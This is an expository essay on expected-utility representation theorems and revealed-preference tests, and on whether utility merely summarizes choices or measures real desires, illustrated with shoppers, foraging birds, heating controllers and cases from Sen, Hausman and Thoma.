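# What expected-utility representation theorems show about the goals of consumers, organisms and controllers

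## What the theorems say, and one set of choices read three ways

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice when outcomes are uncertain. It assigns each possible outcome of an option a number, called its utility. The option's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is, and the theory's one rule is to prefer the option with the higher expected utility. Economists model consumers and investors this way, and many philosophers treat the rule as a standard of rational preference. Biologists and engineers use closely related rules, in which the chooser may be a bird or a heating system.

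Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces the rule to Blaise Pascal, who valued a gamble at its average payout in money, and to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 replaced the money with the satisfaction it brings, because an extra coin matters less to the rich. But this satisfaction, or utility, can't be observed directly, and in the early twentieth century economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that choices reveal only an order of preference. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit that order, but so do 100, 0 and −8, an example from the philosophy textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

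A representation theorem is a proof that a numerical rule, here maximizing expected utility, can match any preferences that obey certain axioms. Frank Ramsey sketched one in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler one in 1944, and Leonard Savage published the best-known extension in 1954. All of them derive utilities from preferences, whereas everyday explanation starts with what people value and uses it to explain what they choose. This reversal makes the results very widely usable, but it also leaves room for dispute about what a utility is.

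### Preferences and lotteries

A preference relation is a ranking of options. The notation L ≽ M means that L ranks at least as high as M, L ≻ M that it ranks strictly higher, and L ~ M that the two tie, so the chooser is indifferent. The ranking can be interpreted as a record of choices or of attitudes, and the interpretation affects how plausible the axioms look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of comparing a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. A person may have no view about which is better, so a ranking of their attitudes may have a gap. But if "preference" means only what the person would pick, and the person has to pick something, then the ranking has no gaps.

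If a ranking of finitely many options compares every pair and has no cycles, anyone can number the options so that higher means better. But numbers that capture only the order are not enough to calculate expected utility, which is an average weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella and a 0.6 chance of rain. Suppose walking dry and unencumbered has utility 10, carrying the umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now better, with a score of 4.4 against 4. Something beyond the order of the outcomes must therefore fix the utilities for the rule of maximizing expected utility to have any content.

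Von Neumann and Morgenstern got the extra information from lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. The lottery written pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A prize may itself be a lottery, and the theory assumes that such a compound lottery is identical to the simple one with the same final probabilities. Some presentations list this assumption as a separate axiom.

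### The axioms

The theorem has four conditions on a preference relation over lotteries:

1. Completeness. For any lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
2. Transitivity. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which B ~ pA + (1 − p)C.
4. Independence. For any N and any p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Completeness and transitivity are the conditions for an ordinary ranking. Several writers defend them, especially transitivity, with coherence arguments, in which an agent who violates an axiom makes a series of trades that ends in a loss.

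Continuity excludes outcomes so bad that any risk of them, however small, is unacceptable. Many people feel that death is such an outcome, and that they would refuse any gamble between ten dollars and death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory makes the fair point that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

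The theorems depend most heavily on the independence axiom, which has also drawn most of the criticism. Under this axiom, a preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what they have in common. Maurice Allais devised the famous counterexample in 1953. In one version, a ticket is drawn at random from 100. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. The second is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance at $2,500 in the second. No utility function over amounts of money produces both choices, because the first requires 0.34u($2,400) to exceed 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and the second requires the reverse. The axioms therefore rule out some patterns of choice, at least when outcomes are only sums of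 money. The conflict disappears if "nothing, after turning down a sure $2,400" counts as a different outcome from plain "nothing".

### The theorem and the scale

Let the set of outcomes be finite. A preference relation over lotteries on those outcomes satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form au + b, with a > 0.

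One direction of the theorem is easy to prove: anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. The ranking is complete because any two numbers can be compared, and transitive because "at least as great as" is transitive. It is continuous because, if A is preferred to B and B to C, the expected utility of pA + (1 − p)C rises continuously from u(C) to u(A) as p goes from 0 to 1, so it must equal u(B) at some p. It satisfies independence because mixing two lotteries with the same N, with the same weight p > 0 on each original lottery, multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p without changing its sign.

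The other direction, from axioms to numbers, is the surprising one, and its proof shows how to build the scale. The proof assigns u(A) = 1 to the best outcome A and u(C) = 0 to the worst outcome C. These two values are a convention, like the marks for freezing and boiling water on a thermometer. For any outcome B in between, the chooser compares getting B for certain with a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. By continuity, there is a value of p at which the chooser is indifferent. By independence, there is only one, since a higher chance of the better prize is always an improvement. That value of p is the utility of B. For example, if the chooser takes the lottery whenever p is above 0.7 and takes B whenever p is below 0.7, then u(B) = 0.7.

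This single number determines choices that nobody has yet observed. Suppose option X gives a 0.4 chance of A and option Y gives a 0.5 chance of B, with C otherwise in both cases. The chooser is indifferent between B and a 0.7 chance of A, so by independence, replacing B with that lottery doesn't change Y's rank. Y then amounts to a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of A, with C otherwise. X gives a 0.40 chance, so the chooser prefers X. The expected utilities of X and Y are also 0.40 and 0.35, because calculating expected utility in effect carries out this substitution.

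Now let v = 10u + 3, so that A, B and C have the values 13, 10 and 3. Option X scores 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 3 = 7.0, and option Y scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5, so X still ranks above Y. Any transformation au + b with a above 0 preserves the ranking, because the average of au + b is a times the average of u, plus b. A transformation that preserves only the order of A, B and C can change how gambles rank. Squaring u, for example, gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps A above B and B above C. But the chooser prefers B for certain to a 0.6 chance of A (0.7 against 0.6), and the squared values rank these two options the other way (0.49 against 0.6).

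The scales u and v are related in the same way as Celsius and Fahrenheit. Twenty degrees is twice ten in Celsius, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so "twice as hot" means nothing on either scale. Likewise, B has 70 per cent of A's utility on u and about 77 per cent on v, and neither percentage is a fact about the chooser. But B lies seven tenths of the way from C to A on every admissible scale, and that is a fact about the chooser.

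The method can also assign utilities to outcomes outside the original endpoints. If the chooser prefers a new outcome D to A, and is indifferent between A for certain and an even chance of D or C, then 1 = 0.5 × u(D), so u(D) = 2.

### Three choosers, one calculation

So far A, B and C have been letters. The table gives them three meanings, all invented for illustration.

| Chooser | A (u = 1) | B (u = 0.7) | C (u = 0) | Option X | Option Y |
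|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shopper picking a shop | fresh fish for dinner | pasta | tinned soup | shop with a 0.4 chance of fish, otherwise soup | shop with a 0.5 chance of pasta, otherwise soup |
| A bird picking a feeding patch | full energy reserves at dusk | moderate reserves | almost none | patch with a 0.4 chance of full reserves, otherwise almost none | patch with a 0.5 chance of moderate reserves, otherwise almost none |
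| A building controller picking a heating schedule | 21 °C at opening time | 19 °C | 15 °C | schedule with a 0.4 chance of 21 °C, otherwise 15 °C | schedule with a 0.5 chance of 19 °C, otherwise 15 °C |

If the shopper, the bird and the controller each switch at a 0.7 chance of A, and their other choices satisfy the axioms, then each picks X over Y, with expected utilities of 0.40 for X and 0.35 for Y. The proof is the same for all three, since the theorem has no premise about appetite, nervous systems or software. In *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, Levine (2026) is careful to say that a preference relation that satisfies the axioms "behaves as if" it were maximizing the expectation of a utility function. In Levine's version, the outcomes can be whole histories of an artificial agent and its surroundings.

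The rows differ in what the 0.7 represents. In the shopper's row, an economist may take it as shorthand for the point at which she switches shops, while someone more interested in psychology may take it as a measure of how much she wants pasta, on a scale from soup to fish.

A biologist is likely to care about the bird's fitness, meaning its expected reproductive success. Population genetics defines fitness independently of the bird's choices, so it can differ from the utility inferred from them. Suppose that birds with full reserves always survive the night, those with almost none never do, and those with moderate reserves survive nine times in ten. If survival stands in for fitness, B is worth 0.9, and the chance of surviving is 0.45 in patch Y and 0.40 in patch X. A bird that picks X still maximizes its expected choice-based utility, even though it is more likely to die there. Fieldwork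 is needed to find out whether real birds' switch points track survival, because the theorem has no bearing on that.

We can't even tell from the controller's choices whether its utilities came before its preferences. An engineer may have entered the values 1, 0.7 and 0 before the heating first came on, in which case the utilities produced the preferences. Or the controller may make the same choices by following if-then rules that happen to switch at 0.7, with no such value stored anywhere.

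### Savage: probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have stated probabilities, which most choices lack. The shopper in an unfamiliar town, for example, has only her own opinion about which shop stocks fish. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972; first edition 1954) showed how to derive both the chooser's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences.

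Savage's framework has three parts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. His example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, of doubtful quality, still in its shell.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
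| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

Savage infers a person's beliefs from his bets. Suppose someone has a brown egg and a white egg, and an experimenter offers him a dollar for correctly picking a good one, promising to exchange both eggs for sound ones whatever happens. If he bets on the brown egg, then by Savage's definition he considers it at least as probable that the brown egg is good as that the white one is. With enough events, such comparisons determine numerical probabilities.

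For that to work, the preferences must obey seven postulates. The ranking of acts is complete and transitive. Where two acts have the same consequences in some set of states, the ranking of the two does not depend on what those shared consequences are. Savage called the idea behind this the sure-thing principle, and it serves as the independence condition. The ranking of consequences is the same whichever state obtains. The event on which a person would rather stake a prize does not depend on the size of the prize. At least one consequence is better than another. When one act is strictly better than another, the world can be divided into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing the consequence on any one of them would leave the preference intact. The last postulate, a technical one that extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences, is that if an act is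 no better than any of the consequences another act might bring, it is no better than that other act.

From these postulates, Savage proved that there is exactly one probability function P over events, and a utility function u unique up to positive affine transformation, such that the person ranks acts by the sum of P(s) × u(f(s)) over the states s, where f(s) is what act f yields in state s. (This sum applies when there are finitely many consequences.) The converse is false, since a person can maximize expected utility without satisfying all the postulates. For example, a cook whose world has only two states, good egg and rotten egg, could do so and still violate the postulate about unlikely events, because two states cannot be divided finely enough. Adding a long series of coin tosses to the description of the world fixes this.

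The separation of belief from desire rests on state neutrality, the assumption that an outcome's value does not depend on the state. If a dollar were worth more to the person in a world where the brown egg is good, then choosing to bet on the brown egg might reflect the dollar's value there rather than the probability of winning it. Savage saw that the assumption looks false in ordinary cases. Someone going on a picnic may prefer a bathing suit to a tennis racket, and reverse the preference on learning that there will be no water nearby. He replied that owning a bathing suit is not properly a consequence. The consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a useless racket, and those keep their value in every state. For the building controller, the same solution is to replace "21 °C" with "21 °C with people in the room", since heating an empty office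 is a waste.

Describing consequences more richly creates a problem, because Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states. The richer the consequences, the stranger some of these assignments become. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives the example of an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" in a state where the weather is cold. It is hard to see what it would mean to prefer or reject such an act, let alone how anyone could choose it. Theories of state-dependent utility instead drop the assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state, but then choices alone no longer determine the probabilities.

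### The revealed-preference test

Economists can also construct a utility function from a record of what a consumer bought and at what prices. This method is easy to confuse with the theorems above, but it needs no lotteries. *GARP for Kids*, an experimental study of children, credits Paul Samuelson with the starting point in 1938, Hendrik Houthakker and Sidney Afriat with the conditions for consistency, and Hal Varian with the refined version now in use, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

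Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2 in week one, and the prices swap in week two. A shopper with $10 each week buys 2 apples and 4 loaves in week one, then 4 apples and 2 loaves in week two. In week one the second basket would have cost only $8, so if more is always better, she must have strictly preferred the first. In week two the first basket would have cost only $8, so by the same reasoning she must have strictly preferred the second. No utility function that rises with the quantity of goods can fit both choices, because it would have to rank each basket above the other.

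Now suppose she buys 6 apples and 2 loaves in week one, and 2 apples and 6 loaves in week two. Each basket would have cost $14 in the week she did not buy it, more than she had, so neither purchase shows that she prefers one basket to the other. Her choices fit a utility function equal to the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, where a is the number of apples and b the number of loaves. In each week, no basket she can afford scores above 10, and the one she buys scores exactly 10.

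GARP extends the check to chains of any length. One basket is revealed preferred to another if the consumer bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly so if the other cost less. The data pass if no chain of revealed preferences ends in a basket that is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Afriat proved in 1967 that passing is necessary and sufficient for the existence of a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function that accounts for every purchase (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Without the requirement that utility be strictly increasing, a function that gives every basket the same number would fit any data, since a consumer who is indifferent between all baskets could buy any of them.

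The utility in this test ranks bundles of goods that the consumer gets for certain, so the test involves no probabilities or averaging over outcomes. Any order-preserving transformation of the function, such as squaring, fits the purchases just as well, whereas squaring a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility can change how it ranks gambles. A shopper could satisfy GARP in all her purchases and still make Allais's pair of choices, which violate expected utility. Dziewulski and colleagues therefore list the tests for expected utility as separate results with further conditions.

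### What the proofs leave open

A utility function that fits a chooser's preferences may or may not describe something inside the chooser. Buchak separates two disputes, one over whether preferences define utility or only help an observer discover it, and the other over whether utility refers to anything psychologically real, such as strength of desire. The answer to one need not determine the answer to the other. A functionalist, for example, can hold that utility is real and that its role in preference partly defines it. The theorems are compatible with all of these positions, and also with a controller that contains only a list of rules.

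The axioms also don't determine whose good the utility measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility notes that a person may prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, or prefer to die so that a child may live. The resulting utility function represents that person's preferences but does not measure their own welfare. This is even clearer for the controller, because any benefit from a room at 21 °C goes to the people in it, or perhaps to whoever pays for the gas.

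The uniqueness clause covers only functions that represent the given preferences over the given outcomes through expected utility. If we redescribe the outcomes, let their value vary with the state, or allow a numerical rule other than the probability-weighted average, the same choices may fit utilities that are not positive affine transformations of one another.

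## Utility as a summary of choices

On the choice-summary view, a utility function is only a compact description of what someone chooses or would choose. If a shopper prefers fish to pasta, that means only that she takes the fish when she can have either. Amartya Sen found that economists also use "prefers" to mean that an option is better for the person, but the choice-summary view excludes that meaning. Philosophers call the view behaviourism, though its present-day holders apply it only to preference as a technical term. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects the view but thinks an economist can coherently hold it at work and still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white, as a statement about her tastes.

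### From Samuelson to "mindless economics"

The view began as a reaction to a circular explanation. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Samuelson recalled that Austrian economists used to insist that people act to maximize their utility. When challenged to say what utility was, they replied that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximized their satisfaction. Samuelson said that without utility, this argument reduces to "people do what they do".

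In the 1938 paper that started revealed preference theory, Samuelson wrote that once economists stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity, it lost "its only possible virtue as an explanation". Many of his contemporaries had retreated to indifference curves, which join bundles of goods that a consumer ranks equally. He thought the same criticism applied to them, since nobody knows the shape of an indifference curve by introspection either. He instead put conditions directly on purchases. In 1950 Houthakker strengthened these conditions until they had exactly the same implications for demand as ordinal utility theory. Beck observes that the programme set out to remove utility from economics but, with Afriat's later work, ended up supplying tools for constructing it.

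Samuelson argued for keeping the utility function, even if it only redescribes purchases, because it describes them concisely. Physicists can likewise describe the path of a falling apple as the one that minimizes a certain integral, without supposing that the apple deliberates. Such a description is useful because it covers many cases. The principle that light takes the quickest path, for example, covers both its reflection from a mirror and its bending as it enters water, while the rule that light leaves a mirror at the angle at which it arrived covers only mirrors.

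Samuelson's economic example was a firm that buys ninety-nine inputs. Cataloguing its behaviour would take ninety-nine demand functions, each depending on ninety-nine prices. But if the firm's purchases maximize profit, a single revenue function generates all of these demand functions and links them in ways an observer would be unlikely to guess.

An invented firm with two inputs shows the link. It uses x loads of organic fertilizer and y loads of inorganic, and its revenue in dollars is 20x + 20y − x² − 1.5y² − xy. When each costs $10 a load, profit is highest with 4 loads of organic and 2 of inorganic. If the price of organic rises to $15, the best purchase is 1 load of organic and 3 of inorganic. If the price of inorganic rises to $15 instead, it is 5 loads of organic and none of inorganic. The first rise cuts organic by 3 loads and the second cuts inorganic by 2, but each adds one load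 of the other product. These increases are equal because a profit-maximizing firm buys each input until a little more would bring in just its price, and an extra load of inorganic lowers the revenue from further organic by as much as an extra load of organic lowers the revenue from further inorganic. An economist who has watched only the first price rise can therefore predict how the second will change purchases of organic. The prediction is the same whether the manager calculates, copies a neighbour or follows a habit that happens to maximize profit.

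Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage extended this kind of defence to risk in their 1948 paper "The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk". They wanted to explain why many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, although each costs more than it pays back on average. A single utility function of income can fit both habits if it flattens as income rises through the lower range, so that a large loss weighs heavily, and then steepens over a middle range, so that a large prize does too. Friedman and Savage cared whether people behave as if they maximized expected utility, and did not think that householders consult such a curve. They compared householders to an expert billiard player, whose shots an observer can predict well by assuming that he knows the geometry and calculates instantly, though he does neither.

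This "as if" defence is weaker than the choice-summary view. It shows that a prediction can succeed even if the person choosing does no inner calculation, but it leaves open whether utility measures something real, such as how badly the householder wants the prize.

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) went further, arguing against neuroeconomics, which studies choice partly through measurements of the brain. They allowed that psychology might suggest ideas for economic models, but denied that psychological or neural findings could support or refute a model, because it describes only what people choose, not how they choose it. In their example, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), no physiological examination can identify risk aversion, since "it can only be revealed through choice behavior". If an investor's heart races whenever she looks at share prices,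 but she keeps all her savings in shares, she is not very risk-averse in their sense.

### The case for leaving out the mind

The simplest argument for the view is that economists can observe choices. Most of their evidence consists of purchases, contracts and the like, and if a preference is just a pattern in this evidence, they don't need to infer a state of mind from it.

The view also applies very widely, because economists can treat whatever produces the choices as a black box. Samuelson's equations for the firm don't include anyone's desires, and a firm has no single mind to hold them. Spending data often cover whole households, whose members may want different things. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), Thoma adds that even one person chooses sometimes by habit or impulse and sometimes after long thought. She also notes that researchers have fruitfully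 applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. Under the choice-summary view, she writes, the theory covers "all consistent choosers, no matter what their psychology".

A group of consistent people may not choose consistently. Suppose a family of three chooses its holidays by majority vote. One member ranks the sea above the mountains and the mountains above the city. The second ranks the mountains first, then the city, then the sea. The third ranks the city first, then the sea, then the mountains. By two votes to one, the family picks the sea over the mountains, the mountains over the city, and the city over the sea. No utility function over the three destinations fits these choices. A household can have a utility function without having a mind, but only if its way of reaching decisions produces consistent choices.

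Daniel Hausman, perhaps the best-known philosophical critic of revealed preference, takes preferences to be people's overall comparisons of alternatives, which together with their beliefs cause their choices. But in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), he accepts Francesco Guala's argument that committees, other animals and robots can have preferences too, with different causes behind them, and so accepts that his own account covers only human preference. Other defenders of the view that preferences are mental states, such as Dietrich and List in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), concede less.

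The remaining argument, from Samuelson, is about circularity. If an economist infers a utility from a choice and then cites that utility as the cause of the choice, she has explained nothing. The choice-summary view avoids this mistake by dropping the causal claim. On this view, A has higher utility because the agent chooses it, rather than the other way around. Saying that a diner took the fish because she preferred it then only restates that she chooses the fish.

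Many critics regard this as a reason to reject the view, since economists do appear to offer preferences as causes. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a utility function can explain a choice without citing a cause, by showing how the choice fits with many others. The economist Ian Little made a similar suggestion in 1949, in a passage that Thoma quotes. He said that a map of England explains its terrain, although the mapmaker had only the terrain to work from. This seems right, though incomplete. Once we know at what chance of fish the shopper will give up pasta, we can see why she picks one shop over another, which we couldn't have seen from that one choice alone. But the utility function doesn't explain why she likes fish so much, or what would put her off it.

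### Describing choices and recommending them

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mental-state view, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, is better for describing how people choose. But he holds that the choice-summary view is still needed when the theory is used to say how people ought to choose.

The descriptive half of the thesis is easier to accept once description includes predicting choices in new circumstances. Thoma describes someone who normally drinks coffee for the taste but drinks tea before an important meeting to keep calm. Beck supposes that an economist has observed her only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every observation, but so does one that ranks tea first only on meeting days, so the economist can't choose between them from the recorded choices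 alone. Knowing something about her, such as that coffee makes her nervous, would help a good deal. That is awkward for Gul and Pesendorfer, who would let the economist use such knowledge to think of the second function but not to favour it over the first.

The normative half concerns why anyone should maximize expected utility. Suppose that utility measures strength of desire, and that on some scale a man's desire has strength 0 for no holiday, 50 for a weekend away and 100 for a month away. The rule then requires him to be indifferent between a sure weekend and a coin toss between the month and nothing. But he might prefer the sure weekend because he dislikes the thought of ending up with nothing. Someone who holds the mental-state view needs to give him a reason to average strengths of desire. The representation theorem doesn't provide one, because its axioms are about preferences, not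 strength of desire.

On the choice-summary view, the weekend's utility is simply the chance of getting the month at which he would swap, whatever he feels about it. Expected utilities will match his preferences as long as he obeys the axioms, so the theorist has to defend the axioms, with reasons such as the coherence arguments for transitivity. In the words of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the claim that people ought to rank lotteries by expected utility "reduces to the claim that their preferences ought to satisfy the conditions". This is still a real demand, since people who choose as Allais described don't meet it when the outcomes are sums of money.

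If utility only summarizes choices, an adviser can't recommend an option because its utility is higher. She can only point out that ranking it lower would violate the axioms, given the client's other preferences. According to a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, José Luis Bermúdez argues that a theory in which choice reveals preference lacks normative force because it cannot restrict choice in novel situations. He overstates the problem when only the odds are new. Someone who has settled how she ranks a weekend holiday against various chances of a month-long one gets definite guidance about gambles on those holidays that she has never seen before, though she can revise her earlier ranking if she dislikes the guidance. But if she has never compared some kind of holiday with anything, the axioms let her rank it anywhere.

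### The wrong bottle

To record a choice, an observer has to describe the options, and that description may differ from the chooser's own. Suppose that Ana is at a party and has to drive soon. There are two unlabelled green bottles, one of gin and one of sparkling water. She pours herself a glass of gin, thinking that it is water. An observer who knows what is in the bottles records that she chose gin over water. At the next party the bottles have labels, and she chooses water.

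If each choice reveals a strict preference, the first requires u(gin) > u(water) and the second requires u(water) > u(gin). No function satisfies both. The observer could call her indifferent, but she cares very much whether her glass holds gin or water. Her tastes didn't change, and the observer has mistaken her error about a bottle for an inconsistency in her preferences.

Hausman takes cases like this to show that preference can't be the same thing as choice. Without information about beliefs, he argues, "there is no way to infer preferences from choices". In an example he borrows from Guala, two men eat at Pizza Bella Napoli, one because he likes it best and the other because he wrongly believes that the place he likes better is closed. Similarly, a guest who wanted gin and knew where it was would have reached for the same bottle as Ana. The observer can't avoid the problem by working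 out Ana's belief first, because to conclude that she thought the left bottle held water, he has to assume that she wanted water. He could ask her, but Hausman notes that her answer is evidence only if the observer assumes that she aims to tell the truth, which is again an assumption about what she wants.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies by changing how the options are described. She accepts "a limited mentalism" about the options but keeps a behavioural account of the preferences between them. Beck reports her two conditions. The description of an option must be consistent with what the agent believes about it, as long as those beliefs don't contradict one another, and it must include any feature the agent perceives whose presence or absence would change her choice. At both parties, then, Ana chose a drink she took to be water over a drink she took to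 be gin. Any function that gives the drink she took to be water the higher number fits both choices, so the contradiction is gone. The description can omit the colour of the bottle caps if it would make no difference to her, but it must include the drive home if she would have taken the gin on a night when she was walking.

The reply keeps the view coherent but weakens the argument from observability. An economist can tell from a receipt what a customer bought, but not what the customer thought it was. Guala objected that an earlier version of this reply brings back the kind of psychological concept that behaviourists wanted to eliminate. That objection counts against Samuelson's original ambition and against any rule that admits only choices as evidence. It has less force against Thoma, who never based the view on a general suspicion of the mind. She accepts beliefs but keeps desires and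 motives in the black box.

Beck doubts that she can keep them there. The drive home belongs in the description only if it would change Ana's choice, and the obvious reason it would is that she cares about driving sober. He therefore thinks that an economist who looks for such features is collecting information about her motives without calling it that. But an experimenter could find out which features matter by varying them and seeing whether her choice changes, without a theory of why. For someone who holds the choice-summary view, that pattern is all that "caring" means in economics, so Beck's objection will mostly persuade people who already think caring involves something more. The experimenter would still have to know what Ana believed on each occasion.

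A further difficulty is that people have preferences between things they have never chosen between. Hausman says he has never faced a choice between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, and that nothing follows from this about which he prefers. In an election, a person's preference about who wins explains her vote, but no single voter chooses the winner. A defender can say that a person prefers what she would choose if she had the choice. Hausman answers that this is a disposition to choose rather than a choice, that it takes effect only when the person believes she has the options, and that such a disposition is itself a mental preference.

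That last step is open to question. A heating controller is disposed to switch on when its sensor registers 15 °C, and few people would call this a desire. But the two sides are now much closer than in 1938. Both agree that Ana would take the water if she knew which bottle it was in, and that this remains true while she is pouring the gin. They disagree about whether this fact about Ana consists in a state of hers that causes her choices.

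## Utility as a measure of what an agent wants

On the mental-state view, Ana's preference for water is a state that helps cause her choices, and utility measures the strength of such states. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* defends this view with an argument meant to persuade even economists who care only about predicting choices. These economists can dismiss the usual objections to behaviourism, such as that choices are a poor guide to welfare. Dietrich and List argue that they still have reason to believe in preferences, for the same reason that physicists believe in electrons.

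### From choices to unobserved states

The argument has three premises:

1. The best theories of economic choice all contain something that plays the role of a preference or a belief, such as a ranking, a utility function or a probability function.
2. In any normal science, if the best theory could not be true without some entity, scientists should provisionally treat that entity as real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theory.
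3. Economics is a normal science.

Economists should therefore provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real. Nobody sees electrons directly either, only the trails of condensed vapour they leave in a cloud chamber, but few people doubt that electrons exist.

Dietrich and List argue that if a utility function corresponds to something real, that thing is probably mental. They hold that mental states are at least partly defined by the role they play. Beliefs represent the agent's surroundings and preferences motivate its actions, so a state that does either is probably mental.

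Someone who thinks that a theory only has to fit the observations will reject the second premise, but that view treats electrons the same way as desires. The first premise supports only a limited conclusion, because prospect theory, the best-known rival to expected utility as a description of how people choose, also contains beliefs and values. The argument therefore supports the reality of preferences of some kind, but not of the particular number 0.7 that expected utility theory assigns to the shopper's pasta. Dietrich and List accept that a good theory may idealize the states it describes, and that the best theory of choice may not involve maximizing anything.

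Dietrich and List also separate two claims that are often combined under the name of revealed preference: that economists may use only choices as evidence, and that economic theories are only about choices. An economist can accept the restriction on evidence and still believe in preferences, just as archaeologists study pots to learn about the people who used them. Dietrich and List see no good reason for the restriction, either. Economists can use people's reports about themselves, or even brain scans, just as biologists used microscopes to observe what they couldn't before.

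Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics shouldn't be reduced to neuroscience, but think Gul and Pesendorfer have made a case for a "brainless economics" and mistaken it for a case for a mindless one. Suppose a cat appears in the kitchen whenever its owner prepares food. We would fail if we tried to trace the signals from its nose through its nerves to its legs. But we can explain why it comes by supposing that it wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. This explanation also predicts that if the owner lets it smell food in the living room, it will go there instead.

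### Two guests and a bowl of apples

Two mechanisms can produce the same choices so far and different ones later. Dietrich and List use an example from Sen, in which a man at home always takes the larger of two apples. At a dinner party, he takes the medium apple from a bowl that holds a large, a medium and a small one, because he is being polite. When the large apple has gone, he takes the small one and leaves the medium for the same reason. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices at the party, since the first puts medium above small and the second puts small above medium.

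Suppose two guests, Ben and Carla, both choose this way. Ben wants to leave the biggest apple for somebody else, while Carla wants the other guests to think well of her. One evening, each of them finds the full bowl while alone in the kitchen, before it goes to the table. Ben still takes the medium apple, but Carla takes the large one.

An economist who had only the records from the dinner table could not have predicted this. For both guests, the records fit a utility function over richer options, such as "the medium apple, with a larger one left in the bowl", and fit equally well a function that depends on whether anyone is watching. To choose between the two functions, she would have needed other evidence, such as the guests' stated reasons or whether they give to charity anonymously.

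Someone who holds the choice-summary view can reasonably reply that Ben and Carla have different preferences on that view too, because they would choose differently in the kitchen. Like the coffee drinker who has tea before meetings, the two guests are awkward for Gul and Pesendorfer, but they don't show that a preference is more than a disposition to choose. To show that, Dietrich and List need their argument from scientific practice, together with the idea that Ben and Carla would have different reasons even if they chose alike in every situation.

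### The thermometer and what it needs

If desires are real states, a representation theorem can explain how to put numbers on them, as the theory of heat does for temperature, without explaining what desires are. A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands as it warms, but temperature isn't the height of the column. The room would be just as warm if the thermometer broke, and its warmth has other effects, such as melting butter. The shopper's switching point of 0.7 is likewise a reading of her desire. She would want the pasta just as much if nobody offered her a gamble, and her desire might also show in how far she would walk to get it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with heat, and noted that precise measurements of heat came after the mathematical theory.

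*The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Elliott 2024) distinguishes two senses of "measurement". One is finding out how much of a quantity something has, for instance by reading a thermometer. The other is explaining why numbers can represent the quantity. We can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or join them end to end. If we give longer rods larger numbers, and give joined rods the sum of their numbers, then arithmetic matches facts about rods. A representation theorem states when such an assignment exists and how much choice we have in making it. For length, we can choose only the unit, so "twice as long" means the same on every such scale.

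Elliott writes mainly about degrees of belief, but the theorems he discusses measure belief and desire together, through the preferences they produce. He compares this with momentum, which depends on mass and velocity. A physicist could describe a way of measuring all three together, but nobody would conclude from this that mass consists in momentum. He argues that it is just as fallacious to conclude that desire consists in preference because a proof constructs utilities from preferences.

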